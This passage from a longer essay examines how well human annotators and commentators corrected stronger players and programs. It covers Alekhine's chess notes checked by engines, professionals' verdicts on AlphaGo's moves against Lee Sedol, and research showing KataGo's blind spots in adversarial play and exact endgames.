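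Eleven pieces were still on the board, too many for the exact tables, and Kingston says only that Alekhine's verdict may be wrong. If Rybka was right, a student of this game would be wrongly taught to improve on a move that did not lose and would learn nothing about the one that did. The missing correction leaves the student no worse off than without a teacher, but it wastes a chance to help.

### The kinds of error

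The New York supplement contains several recurring kinds of error. A game can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Kind of error in the notes | Examples, by game number |
|---|---|
| A good move called bad | 2, 20, 24, 53, 72, 88, 89, 94, 97 |
| A losing move recommended | 9, 26, 96 |
| Blame put on the wrong move | 5, 74, 87, 93 |
| A serious mistake passed over | 16, 69, 78, 79, 87, 107 |
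| A drawing defence missed | 2, 5, 41, 48, 65, 82 |
| The right verdict with faulty supporting moves | 5, 20, 43, 73 |
| Two evaluations apparently switched | 31, 33 |

When Alekhine condemned a good move, he usually had a specific refutation in mind but had overlooked a reply to it. In game 24 he warned Black against capturing a pawn because White could answer with a knight capture. But Black can then win the knight with a queen move, which makes the pawn capture Black's best move. In game 94 his note implies that another capture, 9...cxd4, allows a forced checkmate after White sacrifices a knight. The mate works only if Black accepts the knight. If Black moves the queen instead, Rybka gives Black an advantage of 2.85 pawns, compared with 0.29 after the move played in the game. In games 20, 72, 89 and 97 he also condemned a good move because he overlooked a single reply.

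A few good moves were rejected because of general principles rather than faulty calculation. In game 19 of *My Best Games*, which Alekhine won against Jacques Mieses in 1913, he rejected the capture of a pawn because it would open a line for Black's rooks. According to Kingston, Rybka found no way for Black to exploit the open line. Garry Kasparov had already said the same in a book of his own, which makes the evidence stronger than the engine's analysis alone.

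In the most harmful notes, the annotator recommends a losing move in place of a good one. At move 41 of game 96, Géza Maróczy, with Black, played the best move available. Alekhine recommended a pawn move with check instead, apparently thinking that White's king would have to move. But White can take the pawn, and Rybka then rates White more than four pawns ahead.

In a note to game 2, Alekhine describes an opening line in which White's queen moves back and forth, and calls it an immediate draw. But instead of repeating moves, Black can advance a pawn that traps White's bishop. Serper thinks Endre Steiner probably knew the note and was hoping for a quick draw when he played this line against Capablanca, who advanced the pawn and won.

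Many of the missed defences involve perpetual check, in which one side forces a draw by giving checks that the other can never escape. Kingston lists ten games in *My Best Games*, one of them quoted in the notes to another, where Alekhine was attacking and overlooked ways for his opponent to draw, especially by perpetual check. The hardest example to find is in the New York book. In a line from game 41, Rybka chose a queen move that abandoned a bishop, and Kingston at first thought the program had malfunctioned. Black gives away the bishop, a rook and finally the queen, and then has no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate. Alekhine also made the opposite error, though less often. In a line from game 43, he expected Black to draw by perpetual check, but White's king can escape the checks by walking across the board.

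Kingston noticed that many of the errors come near the end of a variation. This is to be expected, because an annotator who finds an adequate move 97% of the time will get all ten moves of a line right only about 74% of the time, if the errors are independent. The positions at the end of a line also exist only in the annotator's head. In game 10, Alekhine rejected one move because of a threatened checkmate, then later in the same note gave a move that allows the same kind of checkmate.

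A correction can be right even when the line supporting it contains a later error. In game 41 Alekhine wrote that Frank Marshall could have won with 44.Bd3, and Rybka's analysis confirms this. But two moves later in his supporting line, Alekhine chose a queen move that allows Black to defend, when a knight check would have won at once. A player who relied only on his line could have missed the win. In game 9 he correctly recommended a rook move at move 40, but for the next move he gave a capture that lets White force a quick checkmate.

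Self-interest may explain some of the omissions. In game 78 Alekhine made a serious mistake at move 38, and his opponent, Edward Lasker, missed a win one move later. Alekhine mentions neither in his notes. He also left out wins that his opponents had missed in games 43 and 48. In game 43 some critics had proposed a winning queen move for Tartakower, which Alekhine dismissed in his notes. Rybka's analysis supports the critics. Kingston suspects that Alekhine suppressed unwelcome facts, consciously or not, but other notes don't fit this explanation. Alekhine criticised his own best move in game 2 and another of his good moves in game 28, and he was too pessimistic about several lines in game 78.

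Other errors are probably slips of the pen. In game 31, Alekhine recommends a move that supposedly wins for Black but loses, and advises against the one that keeps Black a piece ahead. Kingston thinks he meant the reverse. Such errors are weak evidence about a corrector's judgement, but they mislead readers as much as errors of analysis do.

### Better moves than notes

In the supplement to *My Best Games*, Kingston reports that the moves Alekhine played were much more reliable than the variations in his notes, which contained the vast majority of his mistakes. The comparison somewhat favours the played moves, because the notes to a heavily annotated game can contain many more moves than the game itself. Even so, Kingston found mistakes in the New York notes that Alekhine would surely never have made at the board.

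A player at the board thinks about one position for minutes and loses the game if the move is bad. An annotator covers dozens of positions, and no opponent answers the moves he suggests. Kingston grants that checking a single complicated line by hand could take hours or days, but he doubts that Alekhine was short of time after New York, as the records show little tournament activity for the rest of 1924.

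A corrector's playing strength can therefore overstate the quality of their corrections. The last section's calculations gave the corrector a single accuracy, q, which we would naturally estimate from Elo ratings. If people annotate less carefully than they play, a learner may surpass a teacher's written advice before surpassing the teacher's play.

### Judging moves by the result

Most of the errors above were oversights, which can favour either player, whereas analysis by result, in which an annotator judges the moves of a game by who won it, always favours the winner. Kingston found eight games in *My Best Games* where Alekhine presented his win as the logical outcome of a plan, although it depended on his opponent's mistake at a critical moment. Kingston suggests that Alekhine wanted to appear infallible in the earlier notes because, until 1927, he needed financial backers for a match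 against Capablanca.

Winter gives an example that can be checked without an engine. In 1944 Alekhine, playing White, beat Gallego after a standard opening and the pawn move 7.d4. Pablo Morán's book on Alekhine's last years praises the move with an exclamation mark. The same position arose in 1945, when Alekhine had Black against Antonio Medina and only drew. For this game, the book criticises 7.d4 and recommends a different pawn move. At least one verdict must be wrong, and the only relevant difference is which side Alekhine played.

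Alekhine's notes on Game 97 of the New York book, in which Capablanca beat Yates, show the same bias, although Alekhine was not playing. He wrote that Yates's 19.e5 led to an immediate loss, and that Capablanca's bishop move in reply began the winning manoeuvre. Kingston found that 19.e5 was the only move that kept the game level, and that Capablanca's reply was a mistake. If Yates had taken the bishop with his knight, Capablanca should have lost, or at best had a slim chance of a draw. Kingston wonders whether Alekhine was too much in awe of Capablanca to be objective.

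Other writers have made the same complaint about chess annotation in general. Winter quotes Macon Shibut, who studied the games of the nineteenth-century champion Paul Morphy and argues that writers look for typical errors by Morphy's opponents and want his victories to seem a matter of course. William Hartston, an English master, wrote that most players who annotate their own games justify their decisions instead of explaining them. Winter himself criticises Fine's book on the 1972 world championship match for accusing Boris Spassky of a string of bad moves in games where he could still draw many moves later. If all those moves had been as bad as Fine thought, Spassky could no longer have drawn.

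The magazines that covered Kasparov's 1985 match with Robert Hübner made both of the errors found in the Tartakower game. They criticised Hübner's 14th move, a queen retreat, and proposed a pawn advance instead. Kasparov called the retreat an excellent idea and rejected the pawn advance because of a specific reply. He thought Hübner had lost the game through his 27th and 30th moves, which the magazines had not commented on. Here the check came from a stronger player rather than an engine, and Kasparov had no obvious reason to flatter his opponent's 14th move.

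A bias towards the winner persists however many notes a reader studies, whereas oversights tend to average out. The effect of this bias also depends on how often the learner wins. A learner that has become stronger than everyone else will win most games, and an annotator who judges by results will overlook many of its mistakes in those games. In its few losses, the same annotator will criticize too many of its good moves.

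### Checks with stronger engines

Rybka 3 was good at tactics, but Kingston thought such an engine could not judge most of the strategic advice in Alekhine's notes. Newer neural-network engines can test more of this advice. *Re-Engineering The Chess Classics*, Richard James's 2024 review in British Chess News, covers a book by Steve Giddins and Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster and expert on computer chess. Giddins and Sadler examined 35 games played between 1852 and 1998, using mainly Stockfish, Leela and Komodo. They had engines play each other from critical positions in these games to find out when the eventual winner's advantage had become decisive.

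One of the games is Alekhine's win with Black against Eugene Znosko-Borovsky in Paris in 1933. Alekhine later described a six-step plan that he said led by force to a winning position. In engine analysis, however, White could still draw by waiting with quiet moves after Alekhine had carried out the whole plan, and every engine game in which White did so was drawn. Alekhine had mistaken a modest advantage for a forced win, and White lost because of a pawn move, 33.c4. James adds that the position was easier for Black to play, so the plan was still a good practical choice.

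The book also tests a suggestion that Viktor Korchnoi, a leading expert on the opening, made after his 1997 game against Loek van Wely. Korchnoi thought Black should have answered White's 17th move by advancing a pawn instead of capturing one. The engines rate the position after the advance as much better for White. The disagreement is more about the long-term value of the position than about an overlooked tactic.

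A Chess.com *Book Review* of the same work describes a broader change in how engines value positions. Recent programs put more weight on space and active pieces, and often advance the pawns at the edge of the board. In one old defence they rate White more than two and a half pawns ahead after six moves. Kingston ignored opening theory and could hardly test strategic advice, so a new check of Alekhine's notes might find kinds of error missing from Kingston's list. It might also show that some of the errors on that list were not errors.

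Modern grandmasters also make these mistakes when they work without an engine. In a trial that Levin describes in *Grandmaster Vs. Game Review*, the Brazilian grandmaster Rafael Leitao annotated a game he had never seen, which Gusev won against Auerbach in 1946 with a famous queen sacrifice. Levin compared Leitao's notes with the automatic engine commentary from Chess.com's Game Review and with notes that Gusev published in 1951.

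Leitao approved of Gusev's 11th move, an aggressive pawn advance, and did not comment on his 13th, a natural knight move. Game Review found that Black could have gained the advantage after either move. After the queen sacrifice, Black still had one way to save the game, which began with a pawn capture at move 29. Gusev didn't consider the capture in his notes. Leitao examined it and followed the most difficult line, but missed a queen move three moves later and concluded that Black was lost.

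Game Review called Gusev's 23rd move a mistake although White was still winning after it, and its line after the pawn capture gave White a less challenging move. Its commentary therefore did not show where Leitao's analysis had gone wrong.

Levin chose this one game for its spectacular attack, so it can't show how often grandmasters err. But Leitao underestimated the defender's chances, as Alekhine often had. Leitao's assessments were also close to Gusev's, although they wrote some seventy-five years apart. If Leitao had checked Gusev's notes without an engine, he would probably have confirmed Gusev's verdict that the sacrifice won.

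## How professionals judged unexpected machine moves in Go

Alekhine corrected players of roughly his own strength. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016, Go professionals commented live on a program that turned out to be stronger than any of them. Hardly anyone knew this when the match began, so the professionals' early comments show how experts correct a learner before they realise it has overtaken them.

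Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. They number the lines from the nearest edge. A stone on the third line mainly secures territory along the side, while one on the fourth line has more effect on the area around it and towards the centre, which players call influence.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March. About an hour in, Lee placed a stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo answered with move 37 at P10, on the fifth line and diagonally next to Lee's stone. Players call this a shoulder hit, a move that presses the opponent's stone towards the edge. The usual target is a stone on the third line, which has little room beneath it. Pressing on a fourth-line stone seems to give the opponent a large territory. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*,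 a blog post written between the second and third games, says P10 looks at first like a beginner's move, because White could reply at Q10 and firm up the whole right side.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank (9 dan), was commentating in English with the Go journalist Chris Garlock. According to the blog post, Redmond first took the move for a transmission error and said that P7, which supports Black's stones in the lower right, would have been more normal. He then called P10 very strange and said he didn't know whether it was good or bad. In the Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity*, Garlock says he thought the move was a mistake.

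Other professionals may have been harsher. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one user had read that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at a move and rated it as a middling professional's, but wasn't sure it was this move. Another user thought Takemiya, a 9-dan professional who liked to build in the centre, would have approved, since he had played similar moves even further from the edge.

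Lee stared at the board, left the room and came back. The Daily Herald reported that he took almost 16 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply. He played P11, directly above AlphaGo's stone, to defend the top instead of taking the side territory at Q10.

Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, found the move strange but beautiful, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Three years later, in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, he expressed only admiration, calling the move a moment of inspiration. He also said AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

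That figure measures how unusual the move was for a person, not how good it was. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, said in the Toronto interview that the search can override the preferences AlphaGo learned from human experts when it finds that another move leads to better results. Google DeepMind gives the same odds, one in ten thousand, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost.

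### The later verdict on move 37

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. This is consistent with AlphaGo's estimate because KataGo's policy prior comes from self-play and predicts what a very strong player would choose, whereas AlphaGo's figure predicted what a human expert would choose. Human experts almost never considered the move in 2016, but it is now an obvious candidate for a stronger player.

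According to Wu, though, other moves were about as good, Lee's reply was fine, and the evaluation hardly changed over these few moves. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange (a move and its reply) first and then played the same shoulder hit.

DeepMind's later accounts give move 37 more weight. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis called it the critical move that helped AlphaGo win the game, and the company still calls it pivotal on its website. Observers at the time explained the game in other ways. The *Stonefight* post cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, who blamed mistakes that Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time. Lee himself said after the game that he had never felt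 he was leading (*AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol*, American Go E-Journal, 2016). In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, Kierulf (2016) pointed out on the same day that moves 13 and 15 had already broken professional habits, and that move 37 made those earlier moves work.

Garlock's first thought was wrong, but move 37's reputation is also exaggerated. It was one of several good moves in the position. If Redmond's P7 was another, following his correction would hardly have lowered AlphaGo's chance of winning, and the best-known disagreement in Go, like many others, would have made little difference.

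### Points and the probability of winning

The commentators misjudged move 37 because they had not seen anything like it. They misjudged other moves because they were counting points, while AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, whether by one and a half points or by thirty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black can choose between two moves near the end. After the first, Black wins by 11.5 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5. After the second, Black wins by 1.5 points 96% of the time and otherwise loses by 2.5. (The half points come from the 7.5 points that White received in this match for moving second, which also rule out a draw.) The first move is worth 9.3 points on average and the second about 1.3. A program like AlphaGo plays the second because it wins more often, but to a commentator the move appears to give up eight points.

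People using the two measures can also disagree about who is winning. In *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, Chouard (2016) describes watching the first game in the same room as Hassabis. Towards the end, Redmond said the game was still very close, while Hassabis, who was getting AlphaGo's evaluation from the technical team, frowned and shook his head. Lee resigned soon afterwards. Redmond and Hassabis could both have been right, because a lead of a few points is nearly certain to hold once most of the board is settled. DeepMind's summary describes the game as neck and neck throughout. But Chouard also says the experts commentating in public weren't clear about who was winning, which they should have been able to tell just by counting points.

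The fifth game, in which AlphaGo had White, provides better evidence. Redmond said afterwards that it had been close throughout and that it was hard to tell when AlphaGo was ahead or behind. Fan's commentary on the game, *Challenge Match*, gives AlphaGo's win rate as 56% after move 26, above 70% after move 68, 84% after move 90 and 92% after move 144, about halfway through the 280-move game. Yet Fan also writes that Lee was only a few points behind after move 180. The game was still close in points when, by AlphaGo's estimate, it was almost decided.

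AlphaGo's play in that game fits its aim. When Lee moved into AlphaGo's central area at move 91, AlphaGo did not try to protect it, and a little later it played a solid, modest jump. Fan thought AlphaGo would only play such a move if it evaluated its position as very favourable.

A commentator can use the program's estimate to settle an argument only if the estimate is right, and Hassabis warned after the second game that it isn't always. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, also quotes him as saying that the team was not very confident in the middle of that game, although AlphaGo's estimate gave it a high chance of winning.

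### Professionals' opinions beside AlphaGo's win rates

*Challenge Match* is one of the commentaries that DeepMind published in September 2016. Fan wrote them with two world champions, Zhou Ruiyang and Gu Li. Gu is the player who had reportedly laughed in March. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (Garlock, 2016) reports that they cover the five match games and three games that AlphaGo played against itself shortly before the match.

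The widest gap between the professionals and the program is in the third self-play game, which Fan discusses in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*. After about 83 moves, Gu and Zhou thought White was far ahead and called the game "totally one-sided", but AlphaGo put White's win rate at 51.5%. When Fan told them, the two champions sighed and said that professionals often feel sure of a huge advantage and then lose it after a few soft moves. About twenty moves later, AlphaGo had Black as the favourite at 56%, though White eventually won. One game can't prove that 51.5% was right, but it was a better guide to the next twenty moves than the champions' certainty. Redmond made the opposite error in the fifth match game, which he thought was close when AlphaGo's estimate gave one side a large advantage.

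The commentaries also discuss three moves by which White seemed to throw something away, and the explanation is different each time.

At move 136 of the self-play game, White appeared to give up points for nothing. Gu, Zhou and Fan spent several hours on the move. They first worked out that without it Black would gain more in a later fight in the centre. Then Zhou found a reply that seemed to refute this explanation, because it left White unable to save three stones. Finally they noticed that White could let the three stones die and still come out ahead by using them as a threat elsewhere. The program had calculated further than the professionals, and White's win rate rose to 65% within a few moves.

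Ten moves earlier, White 126 lost territory outright. Fan considers whether AlphaGo was choosing the clearest line of play, but decides that the move must be called a mistake. AlphaGo's tendency to choose safe wins does little to justify the move, because White had no lead to protect. Black's win rate was 56% after move 106 and 53% after move 133.

The hardest case is from the fifth game against Lee. After move 57, many live commentators had found a strong continuation for White on the left side. AlphaGo, playing White, instead played an exchange, moves 58 and 59, that left its group there dead. Fan wondered whether this was another critical blunder like the one in the fourth game, but found that AlphaGo's win rate had barely changed. With the dead stones on the board, a white move at the bottom that would have failed earlier now worked, and White gained a lot there.

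However, an unchanged win rate does not show that the move was sound, because the estimate came from the same program that chose the move. If AlphaGo's search overlooked the commentators' continuation, its win rate was too low before the exchange and would not have dropped when it played the inferior move. Fan grants that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game immediately. Redmond thought that AlphaGo had already gone wrong in the same fight, at move 48, and Hassabis wrote that day only that an early move looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea. The human correction may well have been right. Someone who had just learned about win probability could have excused all three moves as the caution of a program that was ahead, and would have been wrong about at least one.

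The professionals never reached a verdict on some other moves. At move 20 of the self-play game, White attached a stone to Black's in a corner where nobody would have expected it, and the three analysts went through many complicated variations without reaching a definite conclusion. At move 34, White ignored a spot that professionals treat as urgent, and Zhou insisted that he would have played there. Fan concluded that AlphaGo had opened their minds, whether it was right or wrong.

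Such remarks are a reason to be cautious about using the commentaries as evidence. Fan, Gu and Zhou knew who had won and could see AlphaGo's evaluations, and AlphaGo's developer published their work. Kingston suspected that awe of Capablanca had made Alekhine judge his moves too kindly. By September 2016, professionals had a similar reason to judge AlphaGo's moves kindly. Fan calls moves 20 and 28 the most interesting of the self-play game but admits he can't say for sure whether they are good.

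The commentaries also record agreement. Many commentators thought Lee's move 143 in the fifth game was too passive and recommended the move AlphaGo also preferred, although White was winning either way. The veteran professional Nie Weiping analysed the opening by mentally removing pairs of stones that cancelled out. He concluded that White was better, which matched AlphaGo's evaluation.

### Lee Sedol's notes on his own games

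Professionals also misjudge unusual moves when no machine is playing. In *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo* (2022), Knotwilg, a strong amateur who posts on a Go forum, compared KataGo's evaluations with Lee's notes on two games from the start of Lee's career.

In the first game, which Lee won with White against Yoo Changhyuk, Lee criticises six moves that were KataGo's first choices. He calls his own moves 26 and 28 too passive, says Yoo's move 29 goes in the wrong direction, and considers his own reply to it unsuitable for the position. He also thinks Yoo's moves 67 and 69 should have applied more pressure. Lee writes as if he had been struggling since moves 26 and 28, but KataGo's evaluation during the opening stayed between 2.5 points in his favour and 1.9 in Yoo's.

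Lee was right about the move that mattered most. He says Yoo lost the game with move 109 and gives the move Yoo should have played instead. By KataGo's evaluation, Lee's move would have put Yoo 2 points ahead, while move 109 left him 3.5 points behind.

The second game was against Lee Changho in the final of the 2001 LG Cup. Lee Sedol had won the first two games of the final but lost this one and then the title. His notes repeatedly blame his move 12 for his troubles, but KataGo estimates that it lost only 0.7 points. He considers his move 20 a fair choice, though it lost 2.2 points, so a student who trusted the notes would worry too much about move 12. He also calls Lee Changho's move 55 a critical mistake, but it is KataGo's first choice. Again he was right about the crucial moment, around move 100, when he could have simplified the game and did not. Later in the thread, the user kvasir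 reports that another KataGo analysis found almost no errors in the opening, but large losses on nearly every move from 150 to 181.

Like Alekhine, Lee chose good moves at the board and condemned them afterwards. Knotwilg attributes this more to style, pride and remembered feelings than to faulty calculation. That would explain why Lee did best on the decisive tactical moments.

Several readers of the thread objected that KataGo's first choice can be the wrong move for a person. KataGo can take territory early because it can reduce the opponent's territory later, and Lee may have known that he could not rely on doing the same. One reader compared a person who copies KataGo to a mountaineer who follows a mountain goat's path and falls. The objection has some merit, but it applies better to moves 26 and 28 than to a 0.7-point loss that Lee mistook for the cause of his defeat.

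John Fairbairn, who writes books on Go history, added that human judges were never unanimous. When he combined many professionals' comments on the same games, he found moves that some called brilliant, others called bad mistakes, and others thought not worth mentioning. The great player Go Seigen once regretted a move just after the game and decided years later that it had been right. A learner with only human correctors would often have received contradictory corrections.

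### The moves nobody talked about

Discussions of AlphaGo's second game usually mention move 37. AlphaGo made 106 moves in that game, and Kierulf lists three of them as breaks with professional habit. Nobody counted how many of the other 103 the commentators would have played themselves, how many they silently disliked, or how often a silent objection would have been right. There are no such counts for the DeepMind commentaries or Lee's notes either, where the reviewers picked out the comments that interested them. As with Kingston's list of Alekhine's errors, we can't calculate an error rate from these cases.

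*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared KataGo's choices with 5.8 million moves by professionals, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. About 40% were the same as KataGo's. This is lower than the 52 to 56% that Regan and Haworth found when they compared chess masters with an engine, as one would expect because a Go board is much larger and offers more good moves.

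The study shows which moves professionals played, but not which of a machine's moves they would have called mistakes. To measure that, researchers would have to show professionals a stronger player's games one move at a time, ask them to rate every move before they know the result, and check the ratings with an engine that took no part in the games.

### How professional play changed

Professionals began to copy AlphaGo almost at once. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes an early invasion at the 3-3 point, the intersection of the two third lines in a corner. Textbooks advised against this move in the opening because the standard sequence that follows gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out the last exchanges of that sequence, so it kept the territory and gave the opponent less influence. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried this in an official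 game, and Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, had won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's corner sequences, which most players would have rejected because it lets the opponent build a strong wall.

Go professionals had followed authority before AlphaGo, so a new fashion among them is not necessarily an improvement. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an eighth move that was increasingly popular around 1990 and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play. Researchers therefore have to measure the quality of moves to find out whether players improved after AlphaGo.

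Shin and colleagues measured the quality of human moves by comparing the win rate after each one with the win rate after KataGo's choice. Quality was almost flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose clearly. They also looked at the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game on record. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves scored 0.61 lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09, although the other moves had also improved by 0.60. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game.

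Three of the study's results suggest that players did not improve only by memorising the machine's openings. Their moves improved even when they differed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, by which point 99% of games had left every known sequence. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, studied 749,190 professional moves and also found that move quality improved significantly, especially early in the game. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, quality stayed level until a free program became available in early 2017, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

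AlphaGo's games against Lee were public from March 2016, but professionals improved later, when they could see a program's evaluations of their own positions. This timing suggests that watching AlphaGo win was not enough. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise found that people seem to make better decisions when they can observe the program's reasoning. The review also describes a natural experiment in Korea, where Go players doing military service had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This is the strongest evidence that the programs caused the improvement, since both groups had seen the same famous games. Wu also suspects that quick and consistent feedback on their own mistakes has helped human players more than any new opening.

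Beheim found that the arrival of superhuman programs caused only a modest and short-lived disturbance in the distribution of opening moves, across 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. This is compatible with the findings above, because players can keep the same first few moves while handling the next fifty better.

Some of the people who judged AlphaGo also improved. Fan Hui said his defeat had made him a better player, and Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that his world ranking rose from 633 to about 300 by March 2016. Lee won nine games in a row after the match and said he would rely less on feeling and more on precise calculation. These are only two cases, and a winning streak can have many causes.

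The large studies use a program to judge the quality of moves, which probably exaggerates the gain in professionals' play somewhat. Professionals who train with a program adopt its preferences, including any mistaken ones, and a similar program will then score their moves more highly. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep increase since 2017 in how often human players choose the same move as such a program.

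For someone who hopes to keep correcting the program, it matters whether they have come to agree only with its good moves or also with its mistakes. In the earlier example, a corrector with 70% accuracy gave a learner with 90% accuracy 7 good corrections and 27 bad ones per 100 positions. Suppose the corrector studies the learner's games and comes to understand ten more of its good moves. The bad corrections fall to 17, the good ones stay at 7, and the filter's gain rises from 0.9 to 2.9 correct moves per 100 positions. But if the corrector also adopts some of the learner's mistakes, so that only 4 good corrections remain, the gain shrinks to 0.2. The corrector is then less useful to the learner than it was at the start, even though it finds the best move in 77 positions instead of 70.

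## Machine errors that weaker players found

People have caught serious errors by programs much stronger than themselves, although a corrector who has picked up the learner's mistakes can no longer point them out. The first famous case came in AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol on 13 March 2016, three days after move 37.

### Move 78

AlphaGo was playing Black and had an estimated win rate of about 70% when Lee wedged a stone between black stones in the centre at move 78. Gu Li called it a divine move and said he had not foreseen it. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79, but its estimated win rate did not fall until around move 87. Hassabis reported the mistake and the later fall on Twitter during the game.

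AlphaGo then played a series of moves, up to about move 101, that commentators recognised as bad. Programs that maximise their chance of winning tend to play such moves when they are behind. If every sensible move probably loses, the best chance can appear to be a move that works only if the opponent blunders. AlphaGo eventually resigned, and Fortune (2016) reported that Hassabis called the loss a valuable way to identify the program's weaknesses.

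The most obvious errors probably mattered least, because the game had already turned by move 87. A corrector would have helped AlphaGo much more by finding a better move 79, but DeepMind's team identified that move as the mistake only after the program's own estimate had dropped. Lee's move 78 may not have been especially strong. If move 79 was the mistake, AlphaGo had a better reply available, and Lee said in 2019 that he had won because of a bug in the program's response.

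### Groups that KataGo misjudged

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Judging which groups will survive is one of the first things a beginner learns. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that KataGo could badly misjudge this.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes a program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program learned only from its own moves in these games, so it became good at beating KataGo but not at Go in general, and amateurs beat it easily. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. It won by luring KataGo into leaving a large ring-shaped group open to capture, a danger that people can easily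 learn to recognise.

No single Elo rating fits these results. Under the Elo formula, a 97% score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, but losing to amateurs implies a rating below theirs.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo with it, according to Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, which cites a February 2023 Financial Times report. The method also worked against other superhuman programs, so a second engine might have shared KataGo's error instead of exposing it.

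KataGo's developers had begun adding such positions to its training in December 2022, and the retrained networks defended well against the original attacking program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of them won 56% of its games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits (a measure of how much an engine searches) per move. This attacker exploited another ring-shaped group, of a somewhat different size and shape.

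Tseng and colleagues also put a KataGo network through nine rounds of retraining, each against an attacker that had learned to beat the previous version. The final network rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker won 42% of its games at the same high search setting. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one did not remove the weakness either. The variants of the ring look much alike to people, who find them about equally easy to handle. The researchers suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program whose only opponent shares its blind spots is unlikely to discover them.

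Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz in an August 2026 interview that the well-known trick no longer works against KataGo. This is compatible with the results of Tseng and colleagues, whose attackers found new variants instead of repeating the old trick. Two more years of training may have reduced this weakness further, but Morse believes many others remain.

### Positions with exact answers

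An attacker that wins has clearly found a mistake, but most disputes about a move have no such proof. Husna and Müller (2025) avoided this problem in *Analysing KATAGO* by testing KataGo on endgames that a solver can work out exactly.

The study started with 22 puzzles from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each puzzle, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Most of the territory is settled, but several small areas are still in dispute. A solver calculates the value of each area separately and combines the results. It can't play an ordinary opening, so it is far weaker than KataGo overall, but its answers to these puzzles are always right.

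The researchers also made a version of the puzzles with more clearly separated areas. They created easier positions by playing out some puzzles perfectly and by removing areas from one puzzle. The table gives the share of positions in which a strong KataGo network chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

| Set of positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits of search |
|---|---|---|---|
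| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Puzzles with clearly separated areas | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect play | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Reduced versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Many of the easier positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original puzzles have only one or two. A single mistake is enough to lose a half-point win, and when KataGo had to play the endgames out against the solver, it won all the games from the reduced puzzles but only 90.8% of those from the perfect-play positions.

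More search did not reliably help. As the search limit increased in steps from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then declined. In one puzzle KataGo never found the only winning move, and after 25,600 visits almost all of its search went to a losing one. In another it chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It gave the losing moves in that puzzle high win rates throughout, which would have misled a corrector who relied on them.

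Many of the failures involved long corridors of empty points with nearly equal values, where KataGo often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. Dividing the board into parts makes such problems much easier. If four separate areas each contain one line of five moves, the solver can examine those four lines separately. A search of the whole board may have to deal with many of the about 11.7 billion orders in which the twenty moves can be interleaved.

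The solver would also be a poor corrector if it marked every move that differed from its own as wrong. In 125 of the perfect-play positions, one move was better than all others by the solver's measure of local value. With 100 visits, KataGo chose a move of that value 85% of the time but a winning move 97.6% of the time, so most of the moves marked as wrong would still have won.

Neural networks can also misjudge local fights over whether a group survives. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black must let White capture some black stones, then play on the emptied points to capture white stones in return. The solver's network evaluated some positions as the opposite of what they were, though the solver still found the answer by searching. The problem is also difficult for experienced players, so few people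 could have corrected the network.

### A blocked position in chess

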